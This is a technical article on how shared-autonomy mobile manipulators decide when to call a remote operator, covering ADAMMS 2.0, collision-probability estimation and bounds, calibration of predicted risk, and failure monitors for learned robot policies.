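# When a Robot Should Call a Remote Operator: Risk Thresholds in Shared-Autonomy Manipulation

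## What escalation to a remote operator is, and one system built around it

In robotics, escalation is when a robot, on its own initiative, asks a person to make a decision or take control. A mobile manipulator, which is a robot arm on a base that can drive, may do most of its work alone but occasionally need this help. A remote operator is a person elsewhere who sees the robot's situation through its sensors and can approve a plan, correct it or take over. In shared autonomy, the robot and operator divide control of the task, and the division can change while the task runs. The robot can use a threshold to decide when to escalate. It estimates how likely its next action is to end in a collision or a failed task, and calls the operator when the estimate exceeds a set value.

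Al-Hussaini, Thakar and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Supervised Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulators for Safely and Efficiently Executing Machine Tending Tasks*, explain why a factory with small production runs would want a mobile robot for jobs such as fetching a finished part from a 3D printer. A fixed arm at every machine would stand idle for much of the time, while one arm on wheels can go from machine to machine. But such workplaces are only partly orderly. People move chairs and tables, the robot's model of the room goes out of date, and a collision could damage expensive machines. Teleoperation, in which a person at a distance directly controls the robot's movements, protects the equipment better but uses up the operator's time, and steering an arm joint by joint is tedious and unintuitive. Escalation is meant to provide most of that protection while taking a small part of the operator's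 time.

### From the first scan to the robot working alone again

For the printer job, the sequence runs like this:

1. The robot senses. It moves a depth camera, which measures distances, around the printer and builds a three-dimensional model of the machine, the part and whatever stands nearby.
2. It plans a path that takes the arm from its present posture to a grasp on the part.
3. It estimates the risk of the plan: a probability *p* that the motion ends in a collision or a failed grasp.
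4. It compares *p* with the escalation threshold, *τ*. If *p* is no higher than *τ*, the arm moves and nobody hears about it. If *p* is higher, the robot escalates.
5. It alerts the operator and shows enough of the scene for the operator to see what the trouble is.
6. It goes into a safe hold, a state in which it waits without adding to the danger. An arm already halfway inside the printer may have to back out first.
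7. The operator helps, perhaps by approving the plan after all, perhaps by pointing out a better way in, perhaps by teleoperating the arm through the awkward part.
8. The robot resumes on its own.

The robot can make the comparison in step 4 once, before anything moves, or repeatedly during the motion. *Predictive vision-language monitoring for proactive safety in robot task execution* describes a monitor that forecasts continuously. In one trial, a second robot's arm approached the space where the first was collecting objects. The forecast of a collision rose to "likely", above the configured threshold, and the first robot halted, pulled its arm back and made a new plan without an operator's help. Crossing a threshold can thus trigger an automatic retreat as well as a call, and there is little reason to call an operator if the retreat solves the problem.

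Other robots apply the rule to the probability of success instead of failure. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 papers, including one on a giant excavator that plans its own digging and can ask an operator for help when its probability of success is low.

Step 7 has its own risk. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot that bolts pipe flanges together, detects the main faults and lets an operator deal with them. In the experiments, there was still some risk of the robot colliding with itself while the operator was recovering it manually. The developers suspect that this risk depends on the operator's understanding of the situation and skill with the posture display rather than on the hardware, and they plan to test this in a study with several operators. Calling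 for help therefore replaces the risk in the robot's plan with the risk in the operator's manual control, and an estimate of *p* covers only the risk in the plan.

### Who brings the person in

Escalation occurs when a robot calls a remote operator for help, not when an operator watching a video feed sees something wrong and takes over. Satyandra Gupta, then an engineering professor at the University of Maryland, drew this distinction in Robohub's *SMEs need robots that know their limitations and ask for help* (2015), an essay on robots for small and medium-sized enterprises. He called the watching arrangement "human-in-the-loop" and proposed "human-on-call" instead. His students were building RoboSAM, a robot for picking parts out of mixed bins, which called a remote person when it was unsure that it could pick the right part. The person would resolve the specific problem, such as the orientation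 of a part, and leave the rest of the job to the robot. Since nobody has to watch, one person can serve several robots.

Contreras and colleagues call control human-initiative when only the person can change the level of autonomy, AI-initiative when the machine can, and mixed-initiative when both can. Control is mixed-initiative if the robot can escalate and the operator also has a stop button.

The on-call arrangement takes less of the operator's attention but relies more on the robot's estimate. An operator who is watching can catch a mistake that the estimate misses. If the operator is on call and *p* is wrongly low, the robot sends no alert, and the operator learns of the problem only after the damage has happened. Even when an alert does arrive, the on-call operator hasn't been watching, may have just been dealing with another robot, and has to work out what is going on before helping.

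A robot can also ask for help after it has failed. In *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help*, Knepper, Tellex and colleagues (2015) demonstrated a system that detects a failure, asks a human partner aloud for something specific, such as a particular table leg, and returns to full autonomy once the person has fixed the problem. Detecting a failure is easier than predicting one, because it has already happened and the sensors can pick it up. Asking afterward is good enough when a table leg is out of reach, but too late when an arm is heading into a printer. Gupta's economic case rests on situations like the printer, where help beforehand usually costs far less than recovery. For example, a robot that bumps a misplaced part can jam the material handling system and shut down the whole line.

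A robot can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to call. A false alarm is an escalation during a task that would have succeeded without help. A missed failure is a failure with no escalation before it. Lowering the threshold generally turns some missed failures into calls but also causes more false alarms. Banerjee, Palempalli and colleagues (2026), who have caregiving robots particularly in mind, point out in *A Human-in-the-Loop Confidence-Aware Failure Recovery Framework for Modular Robot Policies* that excessive or badly aimed questions give the human partner unnecessary mental and physical work.

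A robot can raise a false alarm even when its risk estimate is correct. Suppose the threshold *τ* is 0.1 and the robot correctly estimates that a plan has a 0.2 risk of failure, and therefore escalates. Four in five such plans would have worked without the operator, so four in five of these calls are false alarms. Whether the calls are worth making depends on how much damage the remaining plans would have caused.

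False alarms are also hard to count, because once the operator has changed the plan, nobody finds out how the original would have ended. To find out, an experimenter has to log the alarm without alerting the operator and let the robot carry on, which is riskier with a milling machine than with a plastic cup.

### ADAMMS 2.0

By 2020 Gupta, then at the University of Southern California, had built a mobile manipulator for the printer job with colleagues there and Jeremy Marvel of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Al-Hussaini and colleagues presented it that November at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The robot, ADAMMS 2.0 (Agile Dexterous Autonomous Mobile Manipulation System), has a wheeled base, a commercial arm with a two-fingered gripper, and many sensors, including depth cameras on the base and arm and a laser scanner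 that detects people and furniture not on the map.

Much of the design addresses operators' complaints about the first version. Its depth camera was fixed to the base, which made it hard to understand the situation quickly. The system didn't predict collisions, so operators had to move the robot very slowly. The base's planned routes ran so close to obstacles that a small change in the map led to a collision, and it was hard to check beforehand that a route was safe.

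In the new version, the operator gives the base a goal near the printer, and the base drives there by itself. The operator can stop it close to the machine and adjust its position manually. The operator then picks a scanning pattern from a list, the arm moves its camera along that pattern, and software stitches the views into a model. The operator marks the part in the model and chooses a gripper pose just short of the grasp. The software finds arm postures that would reach that pose and draws them on the screen, green if they are collision-free and red if not. A planner computes the motion, and the operator can watch it in simulation before the real arm moves.

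The system shows the operator a risk for the plan along with the simulation. It computes this risk from the uncertainty in its model of the scene, which it measures by scanning repeatedly and checking how far the scans disagree. If the plan looks good, the operator authorizes it. If it looks doubtful, the operator can add intermediate goals for the motion, and the planner returns a new plan with a new risk. The operator can repeat this as often as they like. If the planner seems unable to find an acceptable plan, the operator stops using it and teleoperates the robot. The operator can also watch an approved motion as it runs and stop it if a collision looks likely.

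The operator always controls the last few centimetres manually, nudging the gripper towards the part with on-screen buttons. The software checks each nudge before the arm moves. If a nudge would cause a collision, the arm stays still and a warning appears.

Less of this is escalation than the risk display might suggest. The closest feature is an alert that the system can give the operator to use caution when the uncertainty around the object passes a threshold. But that threshold applies to uncertainty in the model, not to the probability of a collision. An uncertain region is harmless if the arm never goes near it, and the arm can still hit an obstacle that is mapped accurately. The alert also goes to an operator who is already involved, having chosen the parking spot, the scan and the grasp. Al-Hussaini and colleagues say they want a single operator to support several robots spread around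 a facility, but the system they described in 2020 is still closer to human-in-the-loop than to human-on-call.

In their trial, six graduate students from the laboratory's own volunteer pool, only two of whom had significant robot experience, guided the robot to a 3D printer and retrieved a part. An expert operator took 14 minutes. The volunteers, who had no training, averaged 24 minutes on their first attempt and 18 on their second. Ease of use was defined as inversely proportional to the gap between a newcomer's time and the expert's, because the robot's own travel time is about the same for everyone. The average gap shrank from ten minutes to four, so by that measure the system became two and a half times easier to use after one attempt.

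Fast operators differed from slow ones in knowing where to park the base so that the arm could reach the part, and in being able to tell whether the part was between the gripper's fingers. New operators kept going back to the three-dimensional view to check the fingers after each nudge.

The times that Al-Hussaini and colleagues report do not show whether the alerts were right. They do not report how many warnings the system gave or how many were justified. They also report no comparison with pure teleoperation, which would show how much operator time the approval of plans had saved. On their measure, a volunteer who ignored a justified warning without consequence would have scored better than one who stopped to heed it. The COVID-19 pandemic postponed the larger trials they had planned.

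The explicit rule came two years later in *Seeking Human Help to Manage Plan Failure Risks in Semi-Autonomous Mobile Manipulation* (Al-Hussaini, Dhanaraj and colleagues, 2022), a journal paper that shares five authors with the earlier one. It describes a framework for "identifying, communicating, and addressing risk". The robot senses its surroundings, interprets cluttered scenes and estimates the probability that its actions and postures will lead to failures such as a collision. If that probability exceeds the threshold for acceptable risk, the system notifies a remote operator and provides information to help them quickly assess the situation and guide the robot.

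In ADAMMS 2.0, the 2020 system, the operator reads the risk on the screen and judges whether it is too high. Under the 2022 rule, the robot compares the risk with a threshold to determine whether to contact the operator. The on-call idea goes back at least to Gupta's essay, but these two papers express it as a risk threshold on a mobile manipulator. The 2022 paper's abstract mentions a demonstration on machine tending and material handling, but gives no threshold value or count of right and wrong calls. It also doesn't say who decides what risk is "acceptable".

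### What a 96% success rate leaves over

Robots have improved a great deal since then. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced what Google DeepMind calls its most capable vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. A humanoid robot running the model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where it took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and set them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. (Contreras and colleagues count humanoids as mobile manipulators.) The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026).

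DeepMind did not disclose the number or duration of the attempts in this pilot, or the pace of the line, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the 96% is the success rate for single brackets, and errors are independent, a tray of ten would be entirely correct about 66% of the time.

Success also varies widely with the task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that in DeepMind's laboratory tests, the same model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug and set it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model managed 0%, 29% and 0%. Progress is fast, but Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% on repetitive work to be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark, which Parada's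 *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) announced in July, measures, among other things, how well a robot's reasoning model predicts whether a task is possible and whether the model asks for human intervention when uncertain.

When a robot becomes more reliable but its alarm does not, a larger share of the alarm's calls to the operator are false. A hypothetical alarm catches nine in ten failures and wrongly goes off in one in ten successes. Over a thousand sweeps with the dustpan, at 52% success, it would call the operator 484 times, and 52 of those calls would be false. Over a thousand tasks at 96% success, it would call 132 times, and 96 of those calls, nearly three in four, would be false. It would also miss four failures.

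## Estimating the probability of a collision

A planned motion will either clear the printer or hit it. The outcome is uncertain only because the robot has inexact estimates of where its gripper and the printer are. To compute the probability of collision, *p*, the robot needs a description of the errors in those estimates and a method for calculating *p* from it.

The base may stand slightly away from where the robot's map puts it, or face a slightly different way. The arm may stray from the commanded path, especially with a heavy part in the gripper. The camera's calibration (its recorded position and angle relative to the arm) may be slightly wrong, and depth readings are noisy. The camera also can't see some spaces, such as the back of the printer's chamber or the area behind a carried part. Most of these errors have a standard deviation, which measures their typical size. The robot has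 no readings from which to compute one for unseen space, and nearly every formula below leaves that space out.

### How a turn of the base grows at the gripper

If the base is 5 mm to the left of its estimated position, so is everything bolted to it, including the gripper. A heading error is worse because its effect grows with reach. If the heading is off by *θ* radians, a gripper at a distance *L* from the centre of the base is off by about *L* × *θ* to one side. At a reach of 1 m, a heading error of half a degree (0.0087 radians) shifts the gripper by about 8.7 mm. The same rule applies to angular errors in the joints and the camera, so an error at the shoulder of an outstretched arm shifts the gripper further than an equal error at the wrist.

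Independent errors combine by their squares:

*σ*² = *σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + …

Suppose that the heading error has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, that sensor noise has one of 5 mm, and that the arm reaches out 1 m. (These inputs are illustrative, not measured.) The total is the square root of 8.7² + 5², or about 10 mm. The plan leaves a clearance *c* of 20 mm between the gripper and the side of the printer, so the arm hits the printer if the combined error in that direction exceeds two standard deviations. If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, the probability is

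*p* = Φ(−*c*/*σ*) = Φ(−2) ≈ 2.3%

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The model is one-sided because an error away from the printer does no harm. Whether 2.3% justifies a call depends on the costs.

The estimate is much more sensitive to heading error than to sensor noise. Halving the sensor noise lowers *p* from 2.3% to 1.4%. Halving the heading error instead lowers it to 0.13%, and doubling the heading error raises it to 13.5%. In this example, better localisation would reduce *p* far more than a better depth camera would. So would parking closer, since *p* is about 0.3% at a reach of 60 cm.

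Heading error moves the gripper sideways, so it raises the risk of hitting the printer's side walls but has little effect on the risk of hitting a wall straight ahead. It matters mainly when the printer's position comes from a stored map. If the robot parks first and then scans with a camera on its own arm, it measures the printer's position relative to itself. The base's error then mostly cancels, and the remaining error comes from calibration, depth noise and arm tracking. This is a good reason to scan after parking, as ADAMMS 2.0 does.

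### What repeated scans can measure

Al-Hussaini and colleagues estimate the remaining error from how much repeated scans disagree when each is taken through a different set of viewpoints. The software merges the scans into one point cloud, in which each point has an expected position and a standard deviation along the surface normal, the direction perpendicular to the surface at that point. Clearance depends on this direction because moving a patch of a flat door one millimetre out towards the gripper shrinks the gap by one millimetre, while sliding it within the door's plane leaves the gap unchanged.

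Suppose five scans put a patch of the door at 494, 498, 500, 503 and 505 mm from the robot. The mean is 500 mm and the standard deviation is 4.3 mm, but five readings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 12 mm. This uncertainty has a large effect on the estimated collision probability, which comes from the tail of a bell curve. With a clearance of 20 mm and no other error, a standard deviation of 2.6 mm makes a collision practically impossible, while 12 mm gives a probability of about 5%.

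Scans can also share an error that their spread doesn't show. If the depth camera reads 5 mm too far at that distance, every pass is off by the same 5 mm. In the worked example, a hidden offset of 5 mm towards the printer would cut the real clearance to 15 mm and raise the risk from 2.3% to 6.7%. Al-Hussaini and colleagues don't publish the formula that turns the spread into a plan's risk, or a comparison between the spread and the true error.

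### Sampling and exact integration

The most general method is Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws a random error for each uncertain quantity, shifts the robot and the obstacles in its model accordingly, checks whether they overlap, and repeats this *N* times. The estimate is the share of trials with a collision. It works for any shape and any distribution of errors, but its own precision is limited. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is

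√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

For *p* = 0.01 and 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The expected number of collisions is ten, but a run could easily produce seven or thirteen. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points takes about 10,000 samples. If 1,000 samples contain no collisions, the true risk could still be as high as 0.3%.

*Fast Certification of Collision Probability Bounds with Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (Dawson, Hofmann and Williams, 2020) reports that a standard collision checker took 0.4 microseconds per obstacle. At that speed, checking 10,000 samples against three obstacles takes about 12 milliseconds. This is fast enough for checking one posture before the arm moves, but too slow for a planner that compares thousands of postures.

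For simple shapes, integration can replace the sampling. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023), in *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty*, enclose the robot and the obstacle in spheres with radii *r*₁ and *r*₂, which touch when their centres are no more than *r*₁ + *r*₂ apart. If both positions have independent Gaussian errors, the vector *w* from one centre to the other is Gaussian too. Its mean is the difference between the expected positions, and its covariance, which describes the spread in every direction, is the sum of the two covariances. The collision probability is then

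*p* = P(‖*w*‖² ≤ (*r*₁ + *r*₂)²)

Thomas and colleagues expand this into an infinite series that a computer can sum in real time, with a known bound on the error from stopping early.

If a round knob of radius 20 mm replaces the printer's flat wall and the gripper is treated as a sphere of radius 30 mm, the exact probability of a collision is 1.5%, not 2.3%. The centres are 70 mm apart, so the clearance is still 20 mm, and the error is still 10 mm in every direction. The probability is lower because some errors that would have carried the gripper into a flat wall now carry it past the knob.

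The result is exact for the spheres but not for the arm. A forearm 400 mm long and 100 mm thick needs a sphere with a radius of about 206 mm, which extends about 160 mm beyond the forearm on each side. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on simulated mobile robots, which a round outline fits much better. They also derived a version for robots and obstacles with polygonal footprints.

They also warn that approximations can underestimate the risk of a collision. One older approximation multiplies the robot's volume by the probability density at its centre, which is reasonable only if the robot is tiny compared with the error. For the gripper and the knob, it gives a collision probability of less than one in a billion.

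### Upper bounds

An upper bound is a number that the true probability can't exceed, given the assumed errors. Using one to trigger an alarm reduces missed failures but increases false alarms, and a loose bound can produce a great many false alarms. Dawson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which would sometimes call for help needlessly but wouldn't miss a real danger.

The simplest bound uses a flat plane. Consider all the relative positions at which an arm link and an obstacle overlap, and place a plane so that this whole region lies on one side of it. The chance of being on that side can't be smaller than the chance of overlapping, and it is easy to compute, because only the error perpendicular to the plane counts:

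*p* ≤ Φ(−*c*/*σ*)

Here *c* is the distance from the expected relative position to the plane, and *σ* is the standard deviation in that direction. The worked example uses this formula. It is exact for a large flat wall but overestimates the probability of a collision with a knob.

The estimate depends heavily on where the plane is placed. An older method places it perpendicular to the line between the two centres. In *Enhanced Probabilistic Collision Detection for Motion Planning Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) first stretch space so that the cloud of possible errors becomes round, then place the plane at the point of the overlap region nearest to the cloud's centre. They also replace ellipsoids with superquadrics, a family of shapes that includes rounded boxes.

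Wang and colleagues compared the bounds with Monte Carlo sampling on 100 random pairs of shapes. For box-like shapes with errors in both positions, the new bound was off by 2.3 percentage points on average and the older one by 20.8. The new bound took 14 milliseconds to compute and the older one 0.2, so they suggest computing the older bound first and the new one only if the older one exceeds the limit. When just one of the two boxes had a position error, however, the new bound was off by 41.5 points on average. The alternatives were off by 49 to 56 points, but even a 41.5-point error would be larger than any sensible escalation threshold.

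Dawson and colleagues find their bounds by inflating the obstacle. They define an *ε*-shadow as a region that contains the whole obstacle with a probability of at least 1 − *ε*. If that region doesn't touch the robot, the risk of collision is at most *ε*. The algorithm grows the shadow until it touches the arm, which gives the smallest *ε* it can certify. This bound is higher than necessary, because the obstacle could extend past the far side of its shadow without hitting the arm. A second step therefore keeps growing the half of the shadow that faces away from the arm.

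In a simulated scene with a simplified arm and three obstacles, a million samples gave a collision probability of 1.2%. The single-step bound was 16.1% and the two-step bound 8.1%, and each took less than 200 microseconds per obstacle to compute. With an escalation threshold of 5%, a robot using either bound would call the operator even though the real risk is below the threshold. The relative error also grows as the true probability falls, so the bounds are loosest for the safe postures in which the robot spends most of a working day.

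All these figures assume Gaussian errors. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties*, drop that assumption for the obstacles and use only the mean and variance of a function that marks the obstacle's boundary. Their bound rests on Cantelli's inequality. For a clearance with mean *c* and standard deviation *σ*, the inequality gives

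*p* ≤ *σ*²/(*σ*² + *c*²)

With the worked example's 20 mm clearance and 10 mm error, this bound is 20%, nearly nine times the Gaussian figure. Certifying a risk of 1% would require a clearance of about 100 mm, which is more than there is room for inside a 3D printer. Under the Gaussian model, 23 mm would be enough.

The method is also slow. A full check of one 15-step motion, with six ellipsoids representing the arm, took about 3.8 seconds. Meng and colleagues therefore compare candidate motions in a physics simulator and certify only the next move before the arm makes it.

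### Adding up links, obstacles and moments

An arm has several links and a workshop has many obstacles, so many different collisions are possible. The usual way to combine their risks is Boole's inequality: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities.

P(A₁ or A₂ or …) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + …

Six links and four obstacles make 24 pairs. If each pair has a 0.2% risk of collision, the posture as a whole has a risk of at most 4.8%. This bound holds however the collisions depend on each other, so it is safe to use. It overstates the risk when collisions tend to happen together, as when the forearm and the wrist would both hit a misplaced shelf.

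A limit on each pair is much weaker than a limit on the whole posture. Wang and colleagues reject a posture if any pair exceeds 5%. With 24 pairs all just under that limit, Boole's sum would be almost 120%, so it would put no limit on the posture's risk. An operator who hears that a robot "keeps collision risk under 5%" should ask whether that applies to a pair, a posture or the entire job.

Summing over time causes a larger error than summing over links. Suppose that the gripper moves along the printer's wall at a constant clearance of 20 mm, and that the software checks 100 postures on the way, each with a risk of 2.3%. The sum is 230%, and it would double if the software checked the same motion twice as often. Treating the checks as independent gives 90%. But if the error comes from the base's heading, it is the same throughout the motion, so the gripper either hits the wall or clears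 it at all 100 postures. The true risk is still 2.3%.

For this reason, Thomas and colleagues compare the risk at each posture with the limit separately instead of adding the risks up. This avoids the absurd totals but can underestimate the risk of the whole path, which lies between the risk at its riskiest moment and the sum of the risks at all its moments. It is near the bottom of that range if one constant error dominates, and nearer the top if the arm passes ten obstacles whose positions are independently uncertain. Monte Carlo sampling handles both cases if each trial draws the constant errors once, runs the whole path with them and counts at most one collision.

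Meng and colleagues bound the total probability of a collision by counting the obstacles' share once and adding a small allowance, for instance 0.1%, in each planning cycle for the chance that part of the arm lies outside its predicted ellipsoids. An eight-second motion with six new plans a second has about 50 cycles, so the allowances add up to about 5%. That is half of the 10% risk tolerance they set for a task in which a robot ties steel bars held by a worker.

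Checking a path only at separate points can also miss collisions between them. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the whole length of paths that a standard planner had found free of collisions at its checkpoints. With no sensor noise, 53% of the paths for picking an object off a table hit something, as did 93% of the paths into a cage.

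Their remedy is the swept volume, all the space that the arm passes through between one posture and the next. Computing it exactly is slow, so they train a neural network to predict the distance from any point to the swept volume, together with a standard deviation for its own error. Refining the paths with the network cut collisions to 5% for the table and 42% for the cage. To allow for uncertainty as well, the planner penalises any stretch of motion that doesn't satisfy

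predicted distance ≥ *α* × √(*σ*²model + *σ*²sensor)

The sensor term is the obstacle's position error along the surface normal, the same direction that ADAMMS 2.0 uses. An *α* of 2 corresponds to a 2.3% tail, as in the worked example. A single check covers the whole stretch, so the number of time steps no longer affects the result, but the 2.3% still applies to one stretch and one obstacle, not the whole job.

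### Do the predicted risks come true?

A risk estimate is well calibrated if about 2% of the motions with a predicted risk of 2% end in a collision. Papers on motion planning usually report how often robots collide but seldom compare that with the risk the planner computed. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) made this comparison in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, but for a wheeled robot with no arm, moving among pedestrians in a simulated corridor.

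In one experiment, the robot's localisation and its forecasts of where people would walk were each deliberately made overconfident or underconfident, and all four combinations were tested at three crowd densities. The average predicted risk was lower than the observed collision rate in all 12 settings. In the densest crowd, with both inputs overconfident, the average predicted risk was 0.09% and the observed collision rate was 4.82%, so a robot that called an operator only when predicted risk exceeded 1% would rarely have called.

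Serfling and colleagues also computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a collision, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. The score in that setting was 0.0472, slightly worse than the score of about 0.046 that a constant forecast of 4.82% would have received.

Part of the shortfall may come from the paper's use of two different definitions of a collision. The predictor computes the risk over a square 0.8 m wide, but the scoring counts a collision whenever the robot's centre is within 0.8 m of a person's, which is a circle with about three times the area. This difference could explain the smaller gaps, such as 0.89% predicted against 1.61% observed, but not a fifty-fold gap.

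Assuming larger errors, the obvious correction, can lower the predicted risk. In the densest crowd, when the pedestrian forecasts were already underconfident, making the localisation underconfident too cut the average predicted risk from 1.59% to 0.76%. The robot sped up, and its success rate fell from 95% to 67%. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution, in which spreading the possible positions over a large area leaves little probability at any one spot, including where the collision would happen.

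The gripper and the knob show the same effect. The clearance stays at 20 mm and only the assumed error changes:

| Error in each direction (one standard deviation) | Exact probability | Flat-plane bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| 30 mm | 11.6% | 25% |
| 100 mm | 2.4% | 42% |
| 200 mm | 0.4% | 46% |

The exact formula gives a lower collision probability when the robot's position is uncertain by 20 cm than when it is uncertain by 1 cm. This is correct, because a gripper that could be almost anywhere probably isn't touching this particular knob, but a robot that uncertain of its position shouldn't be moving its arm near a printer. The flat-plane bound keeps rising towards 50% as the uncertainty grows, so the cruder formula is the safer choice for an alarm here. A robot that uses the exact formula needs a separate limit on position uncertainty.

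Wang and colleagues came closest to a calibration test for arms. They used real cameras to measure the positions and orientations of a bowl, a chair and two boxes, then planned 100 paths for a fixed arm with each of three collision checkers. They ran the paths in simulation, with object poses drawn at random from the real measurements. Paths planned without allowing for error collided in 29% of runs. Allowing for position errors cut this to 9%, still above the 5% limit the planner enforced for each pair. Allowing for orientation errors as well cut it to 2%, but raised the average planning time from 0.5 to 9.6 seconds.

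The 9% is the more instructive result. The planner calculated the risk correctly for the errors in its model, but most of the collisions came from an error that the model left out. The 2% is less conclusive than it looks, because the simulated poses came from the same kind of measurements as the error model, so the simulation would not have revealed a constant camera offset. Wang and colleagues could also treat the robot's own position as known because the arm was bolted down, which isn't possible with a mobile manipulator.

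Chen and colleagues checked whether the standard deviations their network outputs match its actual errors. For a Gaussian, 68.3% of errors should fall within one standard deviation, 95.4% within two and 99.7% within three. For the arm of the Fetch, a commercial mobile manipulator, the shares were 85.9%, 97.9% and 99.5%. The network's standard deviations are therefore too large for ordinary errors and too small for rare large ones. Errors beyond three standard deviations were nearly twice as common as a Gaussian predicts, and a threshold well below 1% depends on how often these errors occur.

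The resulting margins reduced collisions in simulation. Among 150 spheres, with 20 mm of sensor noise, the arm collided in 20% of runs with no margin, 9% with a margin of one standard deviation and none with a margin of two. With the two-standard-deviation margin, it reached its goal in only 69% of runs. In the other 31% it neither collided nor reached its goal, and a robot could reasonably call an operator in such cases. When the obstacles moved, the arm still collided in 9% of runs with a margin of two standard deviations.

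None of this work provides a calibration curve for a real mobile manipulator. Meng and colleagues ran their method on a real arm beside a worker, but they report no observed collision rate to compare with their 10% bound. One reason such data are missing is the number of trials required. Showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a collision, all at that level of predicted risk, and any collision may damage the robot.

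### High risk and high uncertainty

Suppose two plans both have a *p* of 20%. In one, the robot has scanned a narrow gap thoroughly, but its arm strays enough to hit the edge one time in five. In the other, there is a one-in-five chance that a box blocks the path in a corner the camera can't see, and the path is otherwise clear. Another look won't help with the gap, but a look into the corner will move *p* to nearly 0% or nearly 100%.

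*Uncertainty-Aware Non-Prehensile Manipulation with Mobile Manipulators under Object-Induced Occlusion* (Hwang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a simulated mobile manipulator that pushes large boxes across a room. The box blocks the view of the laser scanner on the robot's base, and obstacles can appear behind the box. The robot keeps a map of how recently it has seen each spot. A spot has a confidence of 1 while it is in view, and this drops by a tenth at every time step once it is out of view. The robot therefore relies less on old readings when judging whether a corner is still empty.

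A neural network uses this map and the robot's other readings to predict a distribution of possible values for a collision score, in which a collision *k* steps ahead counts as 0.9 to the power *k*. Hwang and colleagues call the mean of that distribution the risk and its variance the uncertainty. The score can't be compared directly with *τ* because it also depends on how soon the collision would happen. A collision that is certain to happen scores 0.59 if it is 5 steps away and 0.12 if it is 20 steps away.

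In training, the robot received one penalty for actions that raised the risk and another for actions that raised the uncertainty. It learned to step sideways while pushing, which brought the hidden floor into view, and succeeded up to three times as often as the baselines. Removing the uncertainty penalty hurt performance more than removing the risk penalty.

The study had no operator, but the same division applies to deciding when to call one. When the risk is high and the scene is well observed, the robot should look for another path, and call if it can't find one. When the uncertainty is high, it should first move its camera or base to get a better view, and call if no safe movement provides one. Variance alone doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases. For a yes-or-no collision it equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 for both the narrow gap and the hidden corner. A better test is whether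 another look is likely to change the estimate. Hwang and colleagues come close to this test by penalising the change in variance from one step to the next, so that the robot gains only from looks that provide new information.

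## Predicting that a task will fail

A task can fail even when the probability of a collision is low. A robot can take the wrong bracket out of a bin and set it in the tray without hitting anything. A part can slip out of the gripper on a clear path, because the grip depends on friction, weight and force, which a clearance calculation doesn't include. A robot that closes its gripper just short of a mug may open it and try again indefinitely without a collision.

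Failure is harder to predict when a robot's policy, the software that turns what it senses into its next movements, is learned. A system like ADAMMS 2.0 plans a path that other software can check against a model of the scene. A vision-language-action model goes straight from camera images to movements, usually without a scene model or a stated grasp to check. Failure monitors for learned policies therefore use the uncertainty in the model's output, the activations inside its network, the agreement between successive plans, and a forecast of the scene after the next movement.

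### Uncertainty in the model's output

Some vision-language-action models produce movements the way a language model produces text, as a series of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For each token, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary and then picks the most probable one. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.06. If two tokens have 50% each, it is 0.69.

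In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) used such numbers to decide when a robot should ask for help. Their policy, π0-FAST, takes in camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions at each step and outputs tokens for a short burst of movement. For each token, the monitor computes four measures. Two are the entropy and the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability. The other two are epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to reflect gaps in what the model has learned, and aleatoric uncertainty, which is meant to reflect ambiguity in the situation itself. These two are calculated from the network's raw scores because turning the scores into probabilities discards information. Two scores of 1 become probabilities of 50% each, and so do two scores of 10, although there is much more evidence behind the second pair. The measure of epistemic uncertainty is 0.5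 for the first pair and 0.09 for the second.

A small neural network takes these four numbers for all the tokens in order and outputs a help score between 0 and 1. Karli and colleagues trained it in two ways. For strong labels, an expert went through the recordings and marked every step at which the movement didn't contribute to the task. For weak labels, they recorded only whether each run succeeded. When training on weak labels, they assumed that a failed run contains at least one step at which the robot should have asked for help, and that a successful run contains none. The software therefore scores a run mainly by the step with the highest help score. Weak labels take much less work to produce, and Karli and colleagues acknowledge that strong labels are partly a matter of opinion.

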